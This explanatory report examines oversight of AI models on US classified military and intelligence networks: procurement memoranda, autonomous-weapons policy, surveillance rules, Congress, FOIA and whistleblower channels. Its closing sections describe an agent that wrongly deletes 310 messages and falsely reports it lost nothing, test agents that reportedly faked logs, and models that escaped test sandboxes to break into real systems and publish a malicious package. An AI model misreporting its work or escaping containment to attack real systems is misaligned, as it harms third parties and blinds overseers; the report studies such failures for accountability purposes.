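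NSPM-11 may also weaken the limits that providers set. Agencies must ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that the armed forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's approval. They must also end contracts with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with the memorandum's policies, unless the agency head grants a waiver of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) interprets this as an order to end contracts with companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The text is somewhat narrower, since a company that only asks for a limit, or has a contractual limit it can't enforce, cannot disable anything.

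OpenAI could have more trouble because it says it has full control over the safety software running beside its models, and software that can block a soldier's request can arguably "prevent use". OpenAI and the Pentagon could avoid the conflict if the software only raised alerts or if the Pentagon approved each update, but either arrangement would give OpenAI less power than its February announcement suggested.

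### Directive 3000.09 and autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's main policy on autonomous weapons is a directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which covers weapon systems rather than AI generally. It requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets by itself once activated. It would cover Claude or ChatGPT if either became part of such a weapon, even on a classified network, but would not cover a model that sorts intercepts.

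A model that only ranks possible targets for an officer falls between those two. The Pentagon could treat it as an analysis aid rather than part of the weapon, because the officer still selects the target. The directive also exempts cyber weapons, which matters for a model with strong hacking abilities, such as Anthropic's Mythos.

*DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS before the 2023 revision, explains that the directive requires anyone in the Pentagon who wants to develop an autonomous weapon to pass a demanding senior review or qualify for an exemption. The directive does not ban these weapons or require a "human in the loop", though people often think it does.

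Three senior officials approve a design before formal development, and a slightly different group approves it again before the military fields it. The first group includes Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who negotiated with Anthropic over its ban on lethal autonomous warfare and is also trying to get AI to the armed forces faster. His office gives him the expertise to judge a design, but he is hardly an outside check.

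The public learns almost nothing about these reviews. Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to tell DefenseScoop which weapons had been reviewed, according to its article *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Legislators have drafted a requirement for the defence secretary to give notice of waivers, reproduced in AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*.

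NSPM-11 also ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by September 3 and review it every year. A week after Trump signed it, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to warn against a hurried rewrite. He was worried about any revision that shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment over the use of force. In a passage quoted in DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he wrote that the existing rules ensure that weapons work as intended, operate within a limited area, can be stopped by a person and resist enemy manipulation. He warned that weakening the rules could cause friendly fire and civilian deaths.

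Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued in July that updating the 2023 text was a chance to tighten definitions, since people routinely use terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" interchangeably. No new version appears to have become public by early December, so that text is probably still in force.

The Pentagon may be able to set Directive 3000.09 aside without rewriting it. The January 2026 AI strategy gave the Barrier Removal Board a waiver power that, read literally, covers both the directive and the responsible AI strategy that OMB cited as a reason for exempting these systems. It is unclear whether the board has waived either one.

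### Executive Order 12333 and data on Americans

The strongest existing rules for the analyst's work barely mention AI. Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, lets intelligence agencies collect, keep and share information about U.S. persons only under procedures that the attorney general has approved. The Pentagon's procedures, in its 2016 manual 5240.01, cover its intelligence units, including the NSA. They regulate what an agency does with information, so they apply whether or not the analyst uses a language model. The Pentagon can't loosen them without the attorney general's approval.

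Under the manual, an agency needs an authorized intelligence mission before it may deliberately collect information about an American. If an agency collects such information incidentally, it must assess, usually within five years, whether it may keep the information. Analysts should design their searches to return as little irrelevant information about Americans as practicable. When they search unassessed material for information about Americans, they must record why.

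A model complicates these steps. If 300 of the analyst's messages turn out to be from Americans, the manual gives the agency time to decide which of them matter, but the model can summarise them all in a minute. The summary is a new record about Americans and should fall under the same rules as the messages. But unless somebody notices that it contains Americans' information and labels it, it may stay in a shared folder long after the agency has deleted the originals.

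The agency's lawyers and intelligence oversight officers check compliance, and its staff must report questionable activities. Serious reports go to the Pentagon's senior oversight official and to a small board that advises the president. The public can read the manual but seldom sees a report of a violation. This system works best when people recognise a violation. An analyst who sees a colleague look up an ex-wife will know something is wrong, but may not realise that an ordinary request for a summary has produced files on 300 Americans.

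### Inspectors general and civil liberties officers

An inspector general is an agency's internal investigator, who by law also reports to Congress. The Pentagon's inspector general has cleared staff and can demand documents, so in principle the office can investigate the use of AI models on classified networks. But the defence secretary can legally stop an investigation that involves intelligence or operational plans if that is necessary to protect national security, and must then tell Congress. The president can also remove an inspector general, as Trump did with the Pentagon's and more than a dozen others in January 2025. A federal judge later found those dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone.

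No inspector general appears to have published findings about a generative model on a classified network. The closest thing to a known review is a joint evaluation listed by the Pentagon's inspector general (DoD OIG, 2026). It covers how the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, had integrated Maven, the software that once included Claude. The evaluation is classified, and only its title and date, February 10, 2026, are public. It may not have covered Claude, because the agency's part of Maven is largely software that recognises objects in images.

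A report's title may reveal little about its subject. On its web page for *Evaluation of a Classified program FY 24-1* (2025), DoD OIG states that the report contains classified information and that no redacted version is available, so an outsider can't tell whether the programme uses AI.

Inspectors have found the kinds of problems on unclassified systems that would be worth looking for in an enclave. The Pentagon's inspector general audited Advana, which gathers data from 437 of the department's systems. According to MeriTalk, the auditors found that the Pentagon's AI office had failed to put in place several required controls on the connections between Advana and those systems. Integrators make similar connections when they give a model access to an agency's files. But Advana is a data platform, so the audit does not show how well anyone controls a language model.

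The Department of Veterans Affairs is a better comparison. Between October 2025 and February 2026, its inspector general studied the generative AI chat tools the department had given clinical staff. FedScoop reports that the inspector general found "risks for patient safety" and a limited ability to monitor errors, because the department had provided the tools without proper oversight. Patients, reporters and Congress could read the findings. If an inspector found the same weakness in an intelligence agency's model, the agency might fix it, but nobody outside could tell whether it had.

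Civil liberties officers can question a new use of a model before it starts, whereas inspectors usually review it afterwards. A federal law requires the Pentagon, the CIA and several other agencies to have officials who advise on privacy and civil liberties and report regularly, with a public version where possible. But these officials work for the head of the agency, who can ignore their advice. The 2024 framework gave them a definite role in overseeing AI. Without it, their involvement depends more on whether someone in the agency thinks to consult them.

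### An oversight board with one member

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board should be better placed to criticise an agency, because it is outside all of them. Congress set it up to review whether the executive branch's counterterrorism work adequately protects privacy and civil liberties. Its staff can read classified material, and it has published detailed reports on secret surveillance programmes. It could examine a model that an agency uses to find terrorists, but it might have no authority over one used to find smugglers.

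The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board has lacked a quorum since early 2025. It has five seats and needs three members to open an investigation or issue a board report, according to the Cato Institute (2026). Trump dismissed its Democratic members, leaving one Republican appointee, Beth Williams. Two of the dismissed members sued, and a federal district judge ordered the government to reinstate them, but the government appealed. The appeals court put the case on hold while the Supreme Court considered a similar dispute (Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues, 2025, *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*). The appeals court still had the case in mid-November 2026, when James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, urged it to side with the dismissed members.

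The remaining staff have kept working, and in April PCLOB published a staff report, *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), which names Williams as the only board member. According to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026), a spokesperson said that staff reports rely on rules the board adopted in October 2024, when it still had a quorum. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, dismissed the report as a Trump appointee's call for more warrantless spying.

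A report carries more weight when board members from both parties have had to agree on it or explain their disagreement in public. Still, Wyden's complaint does not show that this report's facts are wrong, and the report may well be careful work. The board can't start a new investigation of how agencies use language models until it has three members again.

### The surveillance court

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which is part of the judiciary rather than the executive branch, approves the agencies' procedures for Section 702. That law lets agencies make American technology companies hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. Many of those foreigners write to Americans, so the procedures limit how analysts may search the collected communications.

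The court does not approve AI models. It can learn about a model if an agency describes it when seeking approval for its procedures, or if the government reports that somebody used the model to break those procedures. The law defines a query as using search terms to retrieve information, and a request to summarise everything in a folder may not include any search terms. An agency could argue that only the search that found the documents was a query, and not the model's work on them. The court would probably want to know about a practice that let agencies avoid its limits, but it would have to rely largely on the government to tell it.

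The court's rulings can stay secret even after they are due for release. The court renewed the Section 702 programme on March 17, 2026, and the government had 180 days to declassify and release the ruling. It missed the September 13 deadline, and EPIC sued the Director of National Intelligence's office in November (Rijo, 2026, *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues*). A senator says the court "found major compliance problems", but it is unclear whether any of them involved AI.

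### Purchased location data: one search, step by step

Suppose the analyst's agency, a Pentagon intelligence unit, buys six months of location records from a data broker. The records cover 200,000 phones in a Texas border city, and most of the owners are Americans. On a Top Secret network, the analyst asks a model which phones spent time near suspected smuggling warehouses and who probably owns them. The model produces 40 names, including that of a nurse who visits patients on the same street.

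Such a purchase is plausible, because the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it bought phone location data. The agency said its staff had received permission five times in two and a half years to search the American part of the data. In July 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Hegseth whether the Pentagon currently buys such data and uses AI to analyse it. She also asked whether its AI contracts allowed "incidental, non-targeted surveillance". She requested answers by July 20, but none appears to be public.

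The agency's lawyer would probably start with the Fourth Amendment. In 2018, the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a person's detailed location history from a phone company. Government lawyers have argued that the ruling does not apply to data anyone can buy, and the Court has not settled the question. The surveillance court would not normally review the search, because the agency bought the records instead of forcing a company to hand them over.

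Manual 5240.01 would apply. It classifies information that the public can buy as "publicly available", which makes the collection easier to justify. But an agency that acquires a large or sensitive collection about Americans has to consider extra safeguards, and a record of 200,000 people's movements should qualify as such a collection. The analyst would need a foreign intelligence purpose and should narrow the search as much as practicable. A search for "phones near these two warehouses on the nights of known deliveries" would be easier to defend than one for "everyone who visits this street". The intelligence community also adopted principles in 2024 for handling sensitive commercial data, including location records, though it is unclear how strictly agencies apply them.

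None of the AI rules adds much. M-25-21 would probably treat the search as high-impact if officials acted on the names, but it exempts the network. The 2024 framework might have required testing and a risk assessment, but Trump cancelled it. NSPM-11 forbids the search only if it is unlawful or unauthorized, so the lawyer would still have to rely on the manual to decide. If the agency used OpenAI's model under the amended contract, the ban on deliberately tracking Americans with purchased data might apply. The analyst could reply that the search targeted a foreign ring and that nobody set out to track the nurse. OpenAI's current agreement also excludes the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, so the agency might need a different contract with different terms.

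| Who might review the search | What would prompt a review | What could stop or limit it | What the public might see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency lawyer | A request to approve the purchase or the search | The lawyer may see the data but not the model's output | Nothing |
| Civil liberties officer | Somebody consults the officer, or agency rules require it | The agency head can reject the advice | Perhaps a line in a periodic report |
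| Intelligence oversight officer | A report of questionable activity, or a routine inspection | Missing logs, or staff who don't recognise a problem | Usually nothing |
| Inspector general | A complaint, a request from Congress, or the inspector's own choice | The defence secretary can block the inquiry | Perhaps only a title |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | The board's own decision | No quorum, and authority only over counterterrorism | Perhaps a staff report |
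| Surveillance court | Normally nothing, since the agency bought the data | No authority over an ordinary purchase | Nothing |

The lawyer is likely the only reviewer who will see the plan before the analyst types anything. The lawyer will mostly ask whether the agency may hold and search the records, which is a separate question from whether the model can tell a smuggler from a nurse. The manual requires a justification for the search but doesn't require anyone to measure the error rate, so a lawful search could still produce an inaccurate list.

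A later review would probably depend on a complaint from inside the agency. The nurse is unlikely to complain, because she won't know her name is on the list. If border officers start searching her car every week, she might suspect something, but she would have no reason to suspect a language model. An oversight officer could still find the case by sampling searches at random, provided the agency had logged the prompt and the answer.

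The policy that OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems were supposed to finish in September could require such logs and samples, and could also require agencies to test a model on cases with known answers before using it to name suspects. Agencies could do both entirely inside the enclave, so secrecy is not a good reason to leave these requirements out.

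## What Congress, journalists and the public can find out

Congress has stronger legal powers than reporters to examine a classified programme. Its committees may have learned a good deal about AI models in closed sessions, but little of it has reached the public. Most of what outsiders know comes from Anthropic's lawsuits, a records lawsuit by journalists, and people who spoke to the press anonymously.

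### Who in Congress may look

Members of Congress, unlike their aides, don't need a clearance to read classified information, because the government treats their election as sufficient. In practice, their access depends on which committees they sit on. The Armed Services Committees and the appropriations subcommittees for defence oversee the Pentagon's programmes, while the House and Senate intelligence committees oversee the CIA, the NSA and the other intelligence agencies. An agency may decide that a member who sits on none of these committees has no need to know.

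The National Security Act requires agencies to keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of their activities, including illegal ones. This duty covers what an agency does rather than which software it uses, so an agency could reasonably tell the committees about an operation against smugglers without mentioning that a language model sorted the intercepts. For a few especially secret Pentagon programmes, only the senior members of the defence committees hear anything.

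A single member of Congress can ask an agency questions but can't force it to answer. Committees issue subpoenas, and the majority party controls the committees. In 2017 the Justice Department advised agencies that individual members have no authority of their own to conduct oversight. A senator can still delay nominations or question officials at a hearing. Letters sometimes get answers too. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency disclosed in a memo to Senator Ron Wyden's office that it bought phone location data.

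A member of Congress who learns something alarming may be unable to repeat it publicly. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in Congress, and in 1971 Senator Mike Gravel used that protection to read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. But either chamber can punish its members for revealing secrets, and agencies may tell them less afterwards.

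### The senators' letters

Senator Elizabeth Warren sits on the Senate Armed Services Committee, so she is better placed than most members to get answers. On March 23, Warren (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. She asked Hegseth what milder measures he had considered before labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk, whether the Pentagon had used Claude in Iran after announcing the ban, and how it checked AI-generated targeting information. She asked Altman for the signed contract. She also asked what OpenAI's cleared staff could see of users' queries, and whether its safety researchers could stop a use in advance or would only hear about it later. She gave both men until April 6 to reply.

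The Pentagon seems to have told Warren very little. In her second letter to Hegseth about these contracts, on July 6, she complained that "despite prior Congressional requests" the Pentagon had given no details of the contracts' breadth or substance, beyond saying that they allowed all lawful operational use on classified systems. This time she asked for the full terms agreed with each of the eight companies announced in May, including changes proposed during negotiations. She also asked whether any company had received narrower terms that the Pentagon had refused Anthropic, how the Pentagon compared different companies' models for the same task, and whether any official had discussed Reflection's award with Donald Trump Jr. No reply to the July letter appears to be public, and it is unclear whether Altman answered the March letter.

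In the footnotes to her July letter, Warren cited Pentagon press releases, OpenAI's website and news reports for facts about the classified agreements. She may have received classified briefings that she couldn't cite, but if she had already seen the contracts, she would have had little reason to ask whether their terms were identical. An earlier letter also started from press accounts. *Warren Raises Questions About Pentagon Granting Classified Access to Elon Musk's Grok* (2026), from the senator's office, says the Pentagon had reportedly ignored concerns from several agencies, including the NSA, when it gave Grok access to classified systems.

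The California court, rather than Hegseth, indirectly answered her March question about milder measures by finding no evidence of any in the record.

Six Democratic senators, led by Mark Warner, vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to xAI, OpenAI, Alphabet, Meta, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft AI. *Warner Leads Colleagues in Pressing for Answers on AI Companies' Engagements* (2026), from Warner's office, reproduces the letters. The senators asked which models each company had supplied and at what classification level, and offered to accept the answer by classified courier. They also asked whether cleared engineers had any way to alert uncleared executives to misuse, and whether a contract limited what the company could tell Congress.

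The last question matters most, because a company that found serious misuse would need to know whether it could report it to a committee. The companies had until April 3 to reply, and it is unclear whether any did. The senators did not write to Palantir, although an integrator like Palantir probably sees more of the military's daily use than a model provider does.

### What the 2026 defence act requires

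Congress has more leverage when it writes a duty into law, which it usually does through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual bill that sets defence policy. The 2026 act, which also contains the year's main provisions for the intelligence agencies, became law in December 2025, before the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic became public.

| Section of the 2026 act | What it requires | What Congress receives |
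|---|---|---|
| 1533 | A common framework for assessing the Pentagon's AI models by June 1, 2027, and assessments of major systems by January 1, 2028 | A briefing within 30 days of each main milestone |
| 1535 | A committee of senior officials to set policy on advanced AI | A report by January 31, 2027 |
| 1061 | Notice whenever the Pentagon waives Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons | An unclassified notice within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary |
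| 1512 and 1513 | A security policy for the Pentagon's AI, and security requirements for AI contractors | A status update on section 1513 by June 16, 2026; section 1512 also calls for a report by August 31, 2026 |
| 6602 and 6603 | Tracking of how intelligence agencies' AI systems perform, and testing standards for common uses | Unclear |

Section 1533 comes closest to what the analyst's case needs. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) explains that the section's framework must cover performance standards, testing procedures and compliance with ethical principles. But the act sets no minimum score and doesn't define terms such as "governance structures", so a Pentagon team could satisfy the law with a framework that doesn't require testing how often a model names the wrong person.

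The act also counts a system as "major" only if at least 500 people in the Pentagon use it each year. That is a sensible way to set priorities, since nobody can assess every experiment, but it would exclude a model in a tightly restricted compartment with only 40 users, even if all of them were choosing targets. Basumallik and colleagues similarly object that some of the most powerful systems may serve very few people.

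In June 2026, President Trump's NSPM-11 gave officials 120 days to revise their buying procedures to get the newest models faster. But the assessments under section 1533 need not be done until 2028, by which time the providers will have replaced today's models several times.

The formal requirements of Section 1535 are easier to meet. The steering committee it requires has to meet only once every three months and has no staff or budget of its own. As of June 30, no public document showed whether the Pentagon had set it up by the April 1 deadline. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, asked Hegseth in March for a briefing within 60 days on its plans.

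Congress has required more information about autonomous weapons year by year. The 2024 act required a briefing within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09, and the 2025 act required annual reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Under these requirements and section 1061, the committees should learn of a revised directive, a newly approved weapon or a waiver, but not necessarily of a language model that only recommends targets.

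The intelligence provisions address classified networks more directly. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes section 6603 as covering publicly available AI models in classified environments. The section calls for testing standards that evaluate a model's efficacy, fairness and lawfulness, among other things. According to Lawfare, section 6602 requires each intelligence agency to track similar qualities in the systems it buys or builds. An agency that did this carefully would know how often its model made errors, such as identifying the wrong smuggler. It is unclear whether the intelligence committees would receive these figures without asking for them.

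### The 2027 bills and proposed limits on use

The 2027 defence bill could add more. In May, the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* set out a subcommittee's proposals, including a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities inside the Pentagon (section 1501). Section 1513 would make the Pentagon update its rules for autonomous weapons and for AI that supports or recommends decisions about using force. That would cover a model that ranks targets for an officer, which Directive 3000.09 may not. The proposals also call for a framework for deploying new models quickly (section 1512). The section numbers may have changed as the bill moved through the House.

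According to Basumallik and colleagues, the Senate committee's version sets out policy on autonomous weapons in more detail but does not directly address the existing waiver process.

Neither version appears to have become law by early December 2026. The House passed its bill on July 22 by 216 votes to 212 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Most Democrats voted against it because of the war in Iran, and Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's version a week earlier for the same reason. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House-passed bill with the Senate committee's text. Congress has passed a defence authorization act every year since the early 1960s, often in December, so a final version could follow soon, with or without these provisions.

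A separate bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, would set legal limits on how the Pentagon uses AI. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced it in the Senate on June 2. It would bar the Pentagon from using AI to select nuclear targets or launch nuclear weapons, and would ban autonomous weapons with some exceptions, mainly defensive ones. It would also bar the Pentagon from using AI to track Americans inside the United States, link them to their contacts, score them as threats or compile files on them.

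The bill would probably cover the search of purchased location data that produced the nurse's name, because its list of forbidden purposes includes identifying people across datasets. But the list ends with an exception for activity that federal law expressly authorizes and that has a "lawful and documented predicate". The exception is part of the last item, which is about selecting people for investigation. That makes it unclear whether the exception also applies to the other items, though government lawyers would presumably say it does.

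Gillibrand's bill would also require the Pentagon to keep logs good enough for an investigation and to notify the Armed Services Committees at least 15 days before first deploying a "high-consequence" category of AI. In extraordinary circumstances, the Pentagon could notify them up to 48 hours after deployment. Because the notice requirement applies to categories, the Pentagon might tell the committees once that it was using AI to recommend targets, and never tell them that it had replaced the model. The bill covers the Pentagon, including the NSA, but not the CIA. It went to the Senate Armed Services Committee, and there is no sign that it has become law.

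### The Government Accountability Office

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress and usually publishes its findings. It has staff with security clearances and doesn't answer to the president. In June 2023 it reported that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance for buying AI. It is unclear whether GAO has examined a generative model on a classified network.

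The Government Accountability Office (GAO) could audit the Pentagon's models if a congressional committee asked. It has less power over the intelligence agencies. GAO can normally sue an agency that withholds records, but not over activities the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. An audit of a model used by an intelligence analyst would therefore depend on the agency's cooperation or on pressure from the intelligence committees.

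### The lawsuit for the contracts

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records and sue if an agency withholds them. The Intercept used it, with help from the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, to seek the Pentagon's final contracts with AI companies. The lawsuit produced more than 400 pages, covering the July 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI and some later amendments. The Intercept published its account in September 2026, more than a year after the companies signed.

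The papers describe a closer relationship than the Pentagon's announcements suggested. The companies agreed to advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy and to send engineers and policy experts to its tabletop exercises, which simulate possible crises. Google was also to brief officials on adversaries' "AI tactics and techniques" in classified and unclassified settings. All four contracts mention refining models for "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems".

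Sophia Goodfriend, the Cambridge researcher, thinks the last phrase casts doubt on the limits that Anthropic and OpenAI later advertised. It is fair to ask the companies about this, but the phrase proves little by itself because "autonomous systems" can mean unarmed drones or software agents as well as weapons.

The government redacted many of the pages, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. Later versions of the contracts list additional work for the companies, but the descriptions are blacked out, so readers can tell that the project grew but not how. The Freedom of Information Act exempts properly classified information and commercial information that a company keeps private. Since a 2019 Supreme Court ruling, an agency can withhold such commercial information without showing that its release would cause the company substantial competitive harm. A judge can read the redacted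 text and order its release, but judges rarely overrule officials about what is secret.

Of the released papers, only OpenAI's cover a classified deployment. In September, the government still owed the equivalent papers for the other companies and the corrected "minimal refusal rates" document its lawyer had promised The Intercept. It is unclear whether the government has since released any of these.

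Even unredacted contracts would not show what analysts ask the models. Some of the most important terms would also be missing, because the Freedom of Information Act covers only records that agencies hold. It does not cover an agreement between Anthropic and Palantir unless the Pentagon has a copy. Congress has also exempted many of the CIA's and NSA's operational files from the search that agencies usually do when they receive a request.

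### Why prototype agreements reveal less

The Pentagon made the 2025 awards through "other transactions", agreements it can use for prototypes. Congress created them partly to attract technology companies that would not accept the usual accounting and purchasing rules, which is a sensible trade for an experiment.

The usual purchasing rules also produce much of the public record. In an ordinary purchase, an agency normally advertises what it wants, and if it skips competition it has to publish a justification. A losing bidder can protest to GAO, whose published decision may describe the product and how officials chose it. Most of these rules don't apply to agreements called other transactions, and GAO generally considers only whether the agency was entitled to use one. By statute, the proposals, business plans and technical information that companies submit in confidence are also exempt from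 public records requests for five years.

These exemptions matter more when a prototype becomes a working system. An amendment to OpenAI's prototype agreement allowed it to run on classified networks, so the Pentagon did not have to advertise a new contract for that work. If a prototype succeeds, the Pentagon can often move to full production without holding another competition.

Ordinary contracts can be secret too. Trope notes that Google's original contract for Project Maven, from which the Maven software grew, is not public, and that the government's performance reports on contractors are exempt from records requests. Poulson reports in *Pentagon confirms erasure of Project Maven-related contract records* that the Pentagon deleted public online records of roughly $200 million in AI surveillance contracts, including a $142 million Maven contract. An official cited national security exceptions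 in the purchasing rules. Using ordinary contracts would therefore make the classified work only somewhat more visible.

### Whistleblowers

Insiders can tell Congress about uses of a model that don't appear in any contract. Suppose an analyst at an intelligence agency realises that a colleague there has used the model to build files on Americans. The analyst can report this to a supervisor or the inspector general. A 1998 law also lets employees bring an "urgent concern", such as a serious violation of law, to the intelligence committees through the inspector general. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint is credible, and the head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the committees.

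Whistleblower complaints go to Congress through the agency they concern. In 2019, the acting Director of National Intelligence at first withheld from Congress a complaint about President Trump's call with Ukraine's president, although the inspector general had found it credible and urgent. Congress learned of the complaint because the inspector general told the intelligence committees. Inspectors general may be less willing to do that if the president can easily dismiss them.

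Retaliation against intelligence employees is illegal, but they mostly have to seek a remedy from inspectors general rather than a court. They can also lose their clearance, and with it their job, and courts generally won't second-guess a decision to revoke a clearance.

Members of the armed forces have a simpler route, since the law protects their lawful communications with any member of Congress.

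An OpenAI engineer working at a combatant command would rely on a different law, which protects employees of defence contractors. She could report gross mismanagement, a violation of law related to the contract or a danger to public safety to members of Congress, inspectors general, GAO or a manager at her company who handles misconduct, among others. But the law gives her no new right to disclose classified information, so she still could not share it with uncleared managers at her company, and she would have to use a secure channel to give a member of Congress the classified details. The law also excludes work for intelligence agencies, whose contractors have weaker protections.

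Prototype agreements may cause a problem here too, because the contractor law refers to contracts and grants, and for most purposes an other transaction is neither. A company that had fired an engineer could argue that the law didn't protect her. She might still win, but few people would want to risk their careers while the question is unsettled.

An insider's protection also depends on what she reports. An "urgent concern" does not include "differences of opinions concerning public policy matters", and the contractor law also covers wrongdoing rather than policy disagreements. If a contract allows all lawful uses, an official can approve a lawful use that would horrify most voters, and an insider would have no violation to report. A clear contractual ban would help because an engineer could cite the breach, but a breach by the government might not count as a violation of law.

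None of these routes permits disclosure to a reporter. In 2018 a court sentenced Reality Winner, an NSA contractor, to more than five years in prison for sending The Intercept a single classified report. No whistleblower complaint about a model on a classified network appears to be public, but such complaints would stay secret, so the public can't tell whether insiders have made any.

### How much came from a duty to report?

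The table gives the origin of some of the main public facts about these models.

| What the public knows | How it came out |
|---|---|
| Anthropic can't read the Pentagon's prompts or shut down an installed model | Anthropic's evidence in its own lawsuit |
| The Pentagon tests each new Claude model on imitation tasks | The same lawsuit |
| The military used Claude in the Maduro raid | A newspaper report |
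| xAI accepted "all lawful use" at any classification level | Unnamed sources |
| OpenAI's engineers may work at combatant commands | The Intercept's lawsuit |
| The Pentagon asked OpenAI for "minimal refusal rates" | The same lawsuit, apparently by mistake |
| The wording of OpenAI's limits | OpenAI's own publication of extracts |
| Eight companies agreed to put AI on classified networks | A Pentagon press release |
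| Inspectors evaluated Maven at one intelligence agency | The title of a classified report |

Only the inspectors' title came from routine oversight reporting, and a title provides little information. The Freedom of Information Act also requires disclosure, but it took a lawsuit to get the contracts. The companies and the Pentagon published the other official information voluntarily and decided what to leave out. A different list of facts would change the proportions somewhat, but it would be hard to compile one in which most of the facts came from required reports.

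The committees may have learned more from mandatory reports than the public can see. Some secrecy is necessary, since a detailed public account of how an agency searches intercepts would help the people it is looking for. But that doesn't explain why the Pentagon could not publish its contract limits or the error rates from tests on invented data.

Relying on lawsuits also gives the public an uneven picture. The most detailed evidence is about Claude, because Anthropic had a reason to describe its access under oath, but the Pentagon has stopped using Claude. If the company had accepted the Pentagon's terms in February, that evidence would probably never have become public. Google and xAI have had no such dispute, so much less is known about the models that replaced Claude.

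The next report to Congress that the 2026 act requires by a fixed date is the steering committee's, due on January 31, 2027. It will mainly cover the more advanced AI that the Pentagon expects to have later, and the Pentagon may classify the report.

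## Who learns of a failure inside a classified network

Suppose the analyst's intelligence agency turns its model into an agent with permission to open, move and delete files on a Top Secret network. The analyst asks it to remove duplicates from a folder of 4,000 intercepted messages. The agent compares only the opening lines and deletes 310 messages that begin alike but differ further down. A later step exposes the error, but the agent can't restore the files. It then reports that it removed 310 exact duplicates and lost nothing.

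Commercial models failed in comparable ways outside classified networks in 2026. Anthropic disclosed in September that Claude Opus 4.7 had deleted a real company's records during a cybersecurity test. Agents that OpenAI was testing faked parts of their activity logs, according to a report by the research group METR that Mission Local summarised. No such failure on a classified network is publicly known, which could mean that none has happened or that none has been made public.

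### From a missing message to an incident report

Probably nobody would notice the deletion that evening. The system's log would show 310 deletions, matching the agent's summary, and only a comparison with a backup would reveal that the messages differed. Monitoring software that scores prompts for risk would be unlikely to flag a request to tidy a folder. The first person to notice might be a colleague who remembers a message about a boat and can't find it three weeks later, and she may well assume somebody misfiled it.

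If the user persists, she would probably contact the help desk, which might pass the problem to the agency's cybersecurity team. The Pentagon's manual for handling cyber incidents has categories for intrusions, malicious software and denial of service. An agent that deletes files using permissions it legitimately holds doesn't fit any of them well. The nearest category may be "explained anomaly", which covers events that turn out to be malfunctions. An analyst searching incident reports a year later for AI agent failures might not find this one.

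The official who authorized the system should also be told of the failure, because an agent that misreports its work changes the risk the official accepted. An inspector general or a congressional committee would probably hear of it only if someone thought the loss was serious enough to report.

The National Archives, a civilian agency, might learn of the loss because federal regulations require agencies to report the unlawful or accidental destruction of records to it, whether or not an AI was involved. It publishes a list of these cases. But the agency that lost the files could reasonably say that it had nothing to report because the folder held working copies and the originals were safe in another database. Even if it did report the loss, the public entry might mention the missing records but not the model.

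No general law seems to require the agency to tell the provider about the failure. The integrator would probably hear first, because its software gave the agent permission to delete files. Its engineers could remove that permission within a day. That would be a sensible repair, but it wouldn't explain the false report, and other offices might be running the same weights with the same permission.

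### What Anthropic did after the 2026 break-ins

Anthropic had far more information when its models misbehaved in its own tests. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two days later, Anthropic began checking whether Claude had done anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a search of 141,006 test runs found three cases in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems.

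In each test, Claude was prompted to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text, and was told that it was in a simulation without internet access. A misconfiguration had left the internet accessible. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, a public library of Python code, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application, and stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

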